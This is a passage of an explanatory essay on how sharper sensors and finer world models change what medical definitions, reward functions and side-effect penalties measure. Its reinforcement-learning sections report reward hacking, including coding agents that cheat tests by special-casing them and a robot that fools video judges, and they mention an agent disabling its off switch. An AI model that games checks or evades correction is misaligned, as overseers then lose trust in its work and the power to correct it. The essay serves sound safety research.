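Cardiologists dealt with the extra positive results by splitting the category rather than raising the cut-off again. The 2012 definition called any troponin level above the 99th percentile "myocardial injury", whatever the cause, and the 2018 edition distinguished acute from chronic injury. A heart attack requires acute injury, with troponin rising or falling, plus evidence that the heart is short of oxygen, such as symptoms, changes on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or signs on a scan. Raised troponin is therefore necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient (DeFilippis and Blaha, 2025, *Defining myocardial infarction*).

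A marathon runner or a patient with a severe infection may therefore have raised troponin without having had a heart attack. If tests become more sensitive again, more people may count as injured, but not all of them will count as heart-attack patients. How well the two groups are separated depends on the quality of the added evidence. Two thirds of the reclassified patients in High-STEACS came to hospital with chest pain, which has many causes. Mills and colleagues report that sensitive tests and the 2018 definition together increased type 1 diagnoses by 11 per cent and type 2 diagnoses by 22 per cent.

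The fifth edition, published on 28 August 2026, requires stronger evidence. It replaces the numbered types with primary heart attacks, which start with a sudden problem in a coronary artery; secondary heart attacks, which result from another acute illness; and heart attacks related to a heart procedure. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) says doctors had found the numbered system hard to apply consistently.

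Doctors had often diagnosed type 2 heart attacks from symptoms and troponin alone. To confirm a secondary heart attack, they now need to find either a severely narrowed artery, or new damage or abnormal movement in part of the heart muscle. When researchers applied these criteria to patients with a type 2 diagnosis, most did not meet them, so fewer patients were counted as having had a heart attack.

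Heart surgery shows why a higher cut-off would not have been enough. To diagnose a heart attack caused by bypass surgery, the 2018 definition required troponin above ten times the normal limit (the 99th percentile), along with other evidence. A large international study found that 97.5 per cent of heart-surgery patients exceeded this level. Only levels above 218 times the limit (confidence interval 40 to 318) were associated with a higher risk of death. The definition's fifth edition still suggests multiples of the limit for deciding who needs a scan, and calls them arbitrary, but the diagnosis no longer depends on exceeding them.

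The number of heart attacks diagnosed can also depend on how finely a scan shows damage. When researchers routinely scanned patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, they found new damage typical of a heart attack in as many as 18 per cent. Pooled estimates under earlier definitions put the rate of heart attacks after this procedure at 1.1 per cent. The fifth edition limits the effect of finer scans by requiring both visible damage and an identified problem in a coronary artery when the complication arises during the procedure. A sharper scanner could still add diagnoses in cases where new damage is enough.

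In a Ugandan study, only 43 per cent of health facilities could measure troponin. The fifth edition of the definition specifies which evidence applies in each setting. Where neither troponin tests nor scans are available, it allows doctors to presume a heart attack from symptoms and new changes on an electrocardiogram. A patient with chest pain, a small rise in troponin and a normal electrocardiogram could therefore receive the diagnosis in a well-equipped hospital but not in a clinic without the blood test.

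## Reinforcement learning agents given sharper sensors

In the High-STEACS trial, researchers gave doctors a more sensitive test and tracked their patients' outcomes. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a simulated agent while keeping its goal the same. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. The reward is usually a proxy, a score that is easy to compute and tends to rise with what the designers want. The true reward measures what they actually want, which often includes things the proxy leaves out. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

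In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to measure how reward hacking depends on an agent's abilities. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of many sizes to maximize them. In one task they also varied how well the agent could observe its surroundings, and in another how precisely it could act.

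### An epidemic policymaker with more test results

In the observation experiment, the agent sets COVID-19 restrictions for a simulated community. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues built the simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020). In it, people move hour by hour between homes, schools, shops and hospitals and may infect those they meet. There are five levels of restriction, and the agent can move up one, move down one or stay where it is. It never sees how many people are infected, only statistics from imperfect tests and hospital numbers.

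The proxy reward falls as infections rise and as restrictions tighten. The true reward also subtracts a political cost. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a version of the task in which this cost applies when the government tightens its rules while the infection rate is negligible or very low.

Pan and colleagues raised the rate at which the simulator randomly tests people. Agents with more test results earned about the same proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward.

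More testing reveals an outbreak sooner. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have caught the virus but don't yet feel ill, and the tests make no errors. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of being tested on a given day, the chance of finding at least one case that day is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of being tested, it rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. At the higher rate, the agent can usually tell a town with a few infections from a town with none. This is a refinement in the same sense as in the example of the camera and its cells.

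### How more information can lower the true reward

A small example with invented numbers shows how this distinction can cause harm. Each day the town has no infections with probability 0.8 and a few with probability 0.2. The proxy reward subtracts 2 for business lost to restrictions and 6 for an outbreak that the government ignores. The true reward also subtracts 5 whenever the government restricts people who see no sign of disease around them.

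| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Always restrict | −2.0 | −7.0 |
| Restrict only when there are a few infections | −0.4 | −1.4 |

An agent with too few tests can't tell the two situations apart, so it must treat them alike. It scores best on the proxy by never restricting. Better tests make the policy in the last row possible, which scores highest on the proxy. The agent switches to it, and the true reward falls from −1.2 to −1.4.

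Whoever wrote this proxy could have left out the political cost without noticing, because no agent could time its restrictions well enough for the omission to matter. Good's theorem still holds for the proxy, since free information can't lower the expected proxy reward of an agent that optimises it perfectly. But the theorem doesn't cover the true reward, which the agent isn't optimising, and whether that falls depends on the size of the omitted cost. Early restrictions save 4 on the proxy each time, so a political cost above 4 makes the better-informed agent do worse on the true reward than the ignorant one. With a political cost of 3, the last policy would have a true reward of −1.0, and better testing would help.

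Pan and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour when they compared neural networks of different sizes. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But the rules would have seemed strict to the public when few people were visibly ill. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which reuses the task, also reports that agents trained on the proxy keep restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

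### Finer control in traffic

For the experiment on control, Pan and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which the agent sets the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. If ε is 0.5 m/s², for example, 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.3 becomes 0.5. As they made ε smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

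The paper describes the driving only for networks of different sizes. On a highway with an on-ramp, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the designers wanted a short average commute. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds, but the ramp car is still there when the simulation ends after ten minutes. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.8 m/s, while the average commute lengthens from 50 to at least 67 seconds. Finer control may help an agent exploit a proxy like average speed if doing so requires gentle braking that a coarser agent can't apply.

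### Weighing the evidence

The effect of better testing was small, and it comes from one simulated task with one proxy. The worked example also implies that the proxy reward should rise, but Pan and colleagues found no clear change. The gain may have been too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. They observed early restrictions by varying the network's size, so we can only infer that extra tests lowered the true reward in the same way.

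Besides informing the agent, extra tests may have slowed the epidemic, because the government in the simulator that Kompella and colleagues describe can ask people who test positive to stay at home. By contrast, measuring a shaft with a better micrometer does not change the shaft.

The epidemic reward kept its meaning throughout. "Infections" and "restrictions" refer to the same things at any testing rate, and the formula gives the same course of events the same score. A better sensor changed which policies the policymaker could carry out, whereas for the cleaning robot it changed which floors counted as clean. Writing a detection limit into the epidemic reward would therefore not have helped, but adding the political cost would have.

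As networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies but not under the other four. Three of those four gave too little weight to something the designers cared about: acceleration in traffic, health in the epidemic, and smooth movement in the Atari game Riverraid. The fourth penalised shooting in Riverraid, where larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points anyway. A wrong weight did harm in one case out of four, while replacing, omitting or narrowing a criterion did harm in four out of five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. A harmless proxy can also become harmful with longer training, as when Pan and colleagues trained the Riverraid agent with too little weight on smooth movement for longer and it did worse on the true reward.

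Checking beforehand that a proxy tracks the true reward does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the two in most of their tasks, even where reward hacking occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the same for the epidemic and traffic tasks under ordinary policies. The correlation reflects how agents usually behave, and a more capable agent may behave differently.

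### Does the pattern hold for newer agents?

The closest recent counterpart to the testing experiment is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It gave AI coding agents tasks whose automated tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, some still cheated, for instance by writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Agents could not edit the tests in either condition, so the difference came from seeing them, which helped agents both to fix honest mistakes and to cheat.

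Pan and colleagues' broader claim, that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more, has mixed support. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On matched tasks in *CheatBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer opportunities to cheat than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and cheated less often even when they found one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increases how often they exploit a task's wording. A larger reasoning budget also increased this, but only weakly.

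Other results point the opposite way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. Under this fixed reward, the share of responses that a stronger model classed as reward hacking fell with size:

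| Model size (billions of parameters) | Responses classed as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 33.2% |
| 8 | 19.1% |
| 32 | 18.3% |

Even so, the judge rated 55 per cent of the largest model's responses as worse than before this training.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, such as a database. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests combined the features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The paper counts the gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. Some of it may be incompetence, since a weak programmer can honestly try to make the features work together and fail.

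Greater ability probably makes it easier both to find a shortcut and to do the job properly, so it could either increase or reduce cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as the tasks became harder, which fits this explanation. A stronger model may cheat less on tasks it finds easy and more on tasks at the edge of its ability.

In Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), model size made little difference. Training on the visible reward in small grid puzzles widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety score in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. How a developer trains a model seems to matter a great deal. Among nine recent agents in *CheatBench*, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

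None of these studies repeats Pan and colleagues' experiment by sharpening a sensor step by step and reporting both rewards. The evidence that a capable agent can exploit a fixed reward is much stronger than it was in 2022, but there is still little evidence about sensors in particular.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

Reward hacking can also arise because the judge sees too little, even if the agent's sensors stay the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to give scores that predicted these choices, and trained the robot on the scores.

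OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object. On video, the judges could not distinguish this from a grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges perceive depth, without changing the robot's own senses.

Judges can't see everything that matters on video, however, such as torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty for large torques that the usual rewards for the robot tasks include. They also found that the reward model needed fresh comparisons during training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

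AI models now do some of this judging. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's control program to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores eight images from each attempt. Before training, the program succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. In another 14.1 per cent, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of these wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical robot, training with the reward model raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials.

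Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so the reward model scored it well above most other failures. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Suppose opening either drawer scores 0.6 and every other failure scores 0.1, and training multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(2 × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent, and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 25 per cent. Someone who tracked only the success rate would think the training had gone well.

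Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by redrawing the images so that every object the instruction didn't name was back in its starting position. The reward model then received less visual detail, yet successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. Like the filter on an engineer's drawing, the redrawing discarded detail that the goal didn't depend on. OpenAI's white lines instead added detail that the goal did depend on.

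Extra detail helps only if the judge can assess it reliably. Yao and colleagues added a check on whether a model's answer reflected what was in the image. When the check only looked for keywords, reward hacking increased at all four model sizes, from 25.5 to 27.7 per cent for the smallest, because a model could mention the right objects without using the image. On a separate task, answering questions about charts, they used a large vision model for the check, and reward hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent.

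## Exploration rewards and side-effect penalties that count states

More test results changed what the epidemic policymaker did, but its reward still referred to infections and restrictions. Other rewards refer only to how the agent divides the world into states. Designers sometimes reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely seen, or penalize it for changing states or making them unreachable. In both cases, the total reward or penalty depends on how many states the agent can tell apart.

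### Paying an agent to explore

An agent that learns from rewards learns nothing until it comes across one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several traps before scoring any points, and an agent that tries moves more or less at random almost never gets that far. One remedy is to add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states:

bonus = β/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

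Suppose an episode lasts 10,000 steps and the agent spreads its visits evenly over the cells it can distinguish.

| Number of cells | Visits to each cell | Bonus for the last visit | Average bonus over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus guides the agent only if it differs from place to place, so it is useless when the cells are extremely small or extremely large. Suppose there are 100 cells, and the agent has been to a doorway 400 times and a far corner 4 times. The bonus is 0.05 at the doorway and 0.5 at the corner, so the agent heads for the corner. With a million cells, the doorway and the corner each contain about 10,000 of them. The agent has hardly ever entered the same one twice, so the bonus is about 1 in both places. With a single cell, the bonus is the same everywhere.

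*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) makes the choice of grain explicit. Its method draws k random dividing planes through the space of possible images and records which side of each plane an image falls on. This gives each image a k-bit code, and images with the same code count as the same state. Tang and colleagues tried five values of k on two Atari games and reduced β as k rose to keep the average bonus about the same size.

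| Game | No bonus | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

At 512 bits, the codes picked up trivial details of the Frostbite screen, so every frame looked new, and the agent did worse than it had with no bonus. But on Venture, the finest code gave the best score. Each score comes from only a few training runs, so small differences such as the dip at 128 bits may be noise.

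A 256-bit code has about 10^77 possible values, far more than the number of steps in any training run. Counting still works because similar images usually share a code, so only the number of codes the agent encounters matters.

The choice of details in the code matters as much as their number. For Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues wrote a code by hand from the room number, the agent's position and a few other facts in the game's memory. Rounding the position to a grid of 10 units gave a score of 3,533, compared with 2,598 for a grid of 1 unit and 1,921 for a grid of 60. In another test with the 10-unit grid, adding the enemies' positions cut the score from 5,661 to 1,672. The agent had learned to collect bonuses by watching enemies move in the distance, and it neglected the other rooms. Using random numbers instead of the enemies' positions cut the score less, to 3,112, probably because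 the agent gained nothing extra by standing and watching.

Tang and colleagues also let a neural network learn the code by compressing each frame and reconstructing it. This raised the Frostbite score to 5,214, but the network keeps learning during the game, so a familiar frame can get a new code and be counted as new. They therefore trained the network to keep its unused bits from flipping, and shortened its 256-bit codes to 64 bits.

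A different method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. The original version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), shrinks each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. The researchers found these numbers by trying many combinations. The later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), quadrupled the previous best score on Montezuma's Revenge and beat the average human on Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored no points. This version's downscaling is adjustable, and a bad setting can put every frame in one cell, which prevents exploration.

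With these methods, designers could use the game's score to find a grain that worked, because the score didn't depend on the code. If the agent's vision improved, they could run the search again.

### The noisy TV

Curiosity rewards replace the count with the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. As the agent gets to know a place, the error shrinks and the agent moves on. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested a well-known objection by adding a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent can't predict the next channel, so the error never shrinks, and the agent is drawn to the television instead of the rest of the maze.

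A sharper camera can make this worse. Suppose the screen shows static in which each dot is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for a dot is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. A blurry camera that averages 100 dots into one pixel produces an almost uniform grey image, and the expected squared error per pixel is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. With a camera that resolves every dot, the agent gets a hundred times as much reward per pixel from the same screen.

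*Large-Scale Study* points out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or a partial view of the world can make things just as unpredictable as true randomness does. An agent may therefore stop fixating on one thing when its model improves, and start fixating on another when its camera improves.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Its method uses an approach dating back to 1991, which rewards the agent for learning progress, or how much its predictions improve. Static yields no progress with either camera, so this reward doesn't depend on how sharply the agent sees the screen. It probably doesn't help with trivia that an agent can learn. A robot with an excellent camera might earn rewards for a long time by learning the grain of a wooden floor.

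Other methods try to remove the noise before calculating the reward. One trains a network to keep only the features of an image that the agent can affect, which excludes the picture on a television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers defeated this method by giving the agent a remote control, which let it change the picture. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes the reward in a compressed representation of the scene and adds noise to the predictions, because predicting noise exactly is impossible. Designers who use learned representations like these no longer set the grain by hand, but they still influence which details the network keeps by choosing what to train it on.

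### A penalty for changing things

No game score shows which level of detail is right for an instruction to avoid side effects. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, cite a thought experiment in which an AI must put on a plate "two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else". The instruction specifies a level of detail for the strawberries but not for "do nothing else", which is impossible to obey literally because any movement disturbs the air.

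The simplest penalty is proportional to the fraction of variables in the agent's model that differ from what they would have been without the agent. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward is 1 for taking the shortest path and breaking the vase, 0.9 for going round it, which takes longer, and 0 for standing still. The robot's model contains 20 objects. Going round changes only the box, while the shortest path changes both the box and the vase. The penalty is λ times the fraction changed, with λ = 10.

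| What the model contains | Stand still | Go round the vase | Walk through the vase | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 objects | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | go round |
| The objects and a million details of the air | 0 | −9.1 | −9.0 | stand still |
| The same, plus the effects of the robot's own circuits on the air | −10 | −9.1 | −9.0 | walk through |

In the second row, any movement changes practically every detail of the air, so the robot does best to do nothing. In the third, the robot's model is good enough to show that merely being switched on warms the air and changes all those details too. Every option now carries the full penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the choice. With the second model, no value of λ makes the robot go round the vase. It walks through the vase if λ is below 1 and stands still if λ is above 1.

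Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, warns that an AI could go through this change after its designers have finished testing it. During training, the AI's model might contain only a few causal links, and the penalty would work as intended. If the AI later learned enough physics to see that every action affects every particle within reach, the penalty would reach its maximum for all actions.

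Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the other failure, in which an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions very accurately can't act at all. They advise against limiting its ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid real side effects.

Adding up the sizes of the changes instead of counting them would help with the air in the room, since each disturbance is tiny. The total could settle on a fixed value as the model became finer, as the height of a rough surface does. But in a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow until the whole system is different.

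### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for losing options. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount factor γ is at most 1, so states that take longer to reach count for less. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline s′:

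d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the model, and |S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability.

The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either from the start or on its last move. The starting state is a poor baseline if the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulations, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

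They also tested a simpler penalty, 1 − R(s; s′), which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In another simulation, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Moving the box at all made the baseline unreachable, so the simpler penalty gave the agent no reason to avoid jamming the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalized the corner more heavily, because a box there puts many more states out of reach.

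But the average in the formula gives every state equal weight, so the penalty for an accident depends on how finely the agent models the things involved. Suppose a room has four possible states, because it contains a vase that is intact or broken and a floor that is clean or scratched. With γ = 1, breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, and so does scratching the floor, so each has a penalty of 0.5. Now suppose the agent has a better model, which includes nine positions for the intact vase, and can move the vase freely between them. There are now 20 states. Breaking the vase makes 18 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.9, while scratching the floor makes 10 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the model instead includes nine kinds of permanent scratch and only one position for the intact vase, scratching the floor has the penalty of 0.9 and breaking the vase 0.5.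 An agent that has to choose between the two accidents will therefore avoid damaging whichever object it models in more detail.

When a finer model adds details the agent can't control, the penalty shrinks toward zero instead of reaching its maximum. Suppose the model contains only the vase and the air, and the air takes one of a million configurations at random at each step. An agent then needs about a million steps to encounter any exact combination of vase and air. With γ = 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their discounted tests, the reachability of each combination is only about 0.0001 even while the vase is intact. The penalty for breaking the vase therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

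### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of other goals that the agent might have had. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

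R(s, a) − λ Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The penalty applies to any change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. It covers gains as well as losses, partly to stop the agent from gaining power by disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers really wanted. In their small grid worlds, the auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to states, and as few as five goals were enough to prevent side effects.

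Goals that assign a separate random value to each state also depend on the number of states. In the vase and floor example, suppose these values lie between 0 and 1 and a patient agent settles in the best state it can reach. The best of m such values averages m/(m + 1). With four states, the agent can expect 4/5 before an accident and 2/3 after either one, so either accident lowers the expected value by 0.13. With ten vase states and two floor states, breaking the vase lowers it by 20/21 − 2/3 = 0.29 and scratching the floor lowers it by 20/21 − 10/11 = 0.04. The finer model again makes breaking the vase worse than scratching the floor, and by a larger factor than under relative reachability.

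This version also becomes impractical in larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a video game with billions of states, where agents could not feasibly learn to pursue such random goals. The researchers trained a network to compress the agent's 25-by-25-cell view to a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed existing patterns of green cells. On four tasks, the agent with the penalty caused about 28 to 75 per cent of the side effects of an agent without it.

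An agent penalized for each cell that differed from its starting value caused fewer side effects on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward on all three. On the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, partly because the starting-state baseline penalized it for changes it hadn't made.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tried compressing the agent's view to 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In most settings, using more numbers led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. But 16 numbers worked well when every episode took place in a new environment. The best level of detail depended on the task, as it did with Tang and colleagues' codes.

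### Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the problem that everything an AI does or doesn't do affects the whole future. They give the AI the goal

U = u − μR

where u is the value of its task, R is its impact and μ is a weight. To define R, they suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these belong to the same cell. If X means that the AI is switched on and V is a possible set of values, one version of the penalty is

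R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

The formula takes the largest change that switching on the AI makes to any cell's probability. Each quantity can be crude, but Armstrong and Levinstein want enough of them that even a very capable AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some.

When there are many cells, the maximum can make a large impact look small. Suppose the world without the AI would end up in one of N equally likely cells, and the AI would send it to one of N completely different cells. No impact could be larger under this description, but R is only 1/N. Adding up the differences over all cells gives 2, the highest possible total, but a harmless action also gives 2 if the cells are fine enough to show any trace of whether the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and mention that softer versions might work.

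The penalty, R, also depends on how well the AI predicts, even when its action and the measured variable stay the same. In one of their examples, the variable is the name of the winner of a very close election. On election day, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots. They don't want the breakfast to count as high impact, since many small things could have swung the result. If the AI can't foresee the effect, it gives Alice a 50 per cent chance with or without the apricots, and R is 0. If it understands the voter well enough to give Alice a 90 per cent chance with apricots and a 10 per cent chance without, R is 0.8.

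Armstrong had noticed this dependence earlier. His post *The mathematics of reduced impact* assumes that AIs can't "unravel chaos and entropy" and must rely on averages such as temperature and pressure. He remarks that one proposed measure becomes more useful the more coarsely the AI sees the world.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected that an AI with such a penalty might work hard to cancel its own accidental effects. Suppose it answers a question, the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI might then destroy Florida itself to keep the world on its original course. Another commenter replied that the penalty concerns the AI's beliefs, and that no realistic AI could foresee how a sneeze would affect a hurricane. This defence is plausible for hurricanes but gets weaker as the AI's predictions improve.

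Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure based on detection. An ideal observer looks at a random sample of the data about the future and tries to tell whether the AI was ever switched on. The smaller the share of the data the observer needs, the greater the AI's impact. This measure doesn't require choosing cells, and it doesn't treat all traces alike, since an AI that transforms the world leaves far more traces than one that makes a few paperclips. However, more detailed data would contain more traces of even a harmless AI, so the measure still depends on how finely someone records the future.

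### Do the repairs remove the grain?

Each way of making these penalties usable requires someone or something to decide which differences matter. Choosing coarse variables means listing the differences that count, and physics doesn't determine what belongs on the list. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. The list therefore has to reflect what people value, although the hope behind low impact was to avoid having to specify those values.

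The list may not stay fixed either. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced AI might change its own features to predict better, and its designers would then lose control of the grain. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worry that if R is sloppily defined, a change in how the AI processes its inputs could change what R means.

Weighting the states is more promising. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state in their formula a weight, which people's feedback could help to set. Weights can prevent refinement from changing the penalty. In the model with ten vase states, if the nine intact positions equally share the weight of 1/2 that "intact" had before, each gets 1/18. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 9 × 1/18 = 0.5, the same as in the coarse model, and the penalty for scratching the floor is also still 0.5. This is the inheritance rule from the example of the party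 host, and it has the same drawback. If one of the new positions matters more than the others, the penalty doesn't reflect the difference until somebody revises the weights. The rule also requires the agent to know which old state each new one came from.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) derives the weights from tasks that somebody might later ask the agent to do. An agent that might have to bring flowers in a vase has a reason not to break the vase, but no reason to care about the exact arrangement of the air. A finer model doesn't add tasks to the list. The designers must still choose how likely each task is, and the paper leaves open whether to learn these likelihoods from people.

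Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on attainable utility preservation, argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people judge impact by how much their ability to get what they want changes, not by how much the world changes. If so, a person's description of the world only needs to be fine enough to represent what that person cares about. This sets a minimum resolution and makes further detail harmless, much as the S-filter does for a rough surface.

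One reader of the post objected that to calculate impact in this sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use to make sense of the world. Another thought a rough approximation might be enough, since a slightly wrong penalty should be less dangerous than a slightly wrong goal. Turner replied that the method he favours doesn't require learning people's values. The use of random goals in the grid worlds supports him to some extent, but those worlds had only a few dozen states, and their designers had already left out details such as the air.

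Recent work has focused on the penalty's weight, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of Q and adjusting λ while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Adjusting λ could fix a penalty that has only become too small. In the room with a million configurations of air, multiplying λ by 10,000 would restore the penalty for breaking the vase. But it couldn't help the robot with the box, because no value of λ would make it go round the vase when it used its finer models. The guarantee also covers only what someone has defined as a violation, and they have to decide whether a scratch too faint to see counts.

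## Goals written in a world model that is later replaced

Sharing an old state's weight among new states keeps a side-effect penalty stable only if the agent knows which old state each new one came from, and a new theory may leave this unclear. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. A factory owner who believed this could have ordered a machine to create no caloric, and the order would not have restricted what the machine did. Physicists now know that heat is a form of energy and that friction produces it for as long as the rubbing continues. Every machine with moving parts therefore violates the order if "caloric" means heat, but no machine can violate it if the word means the fluid.

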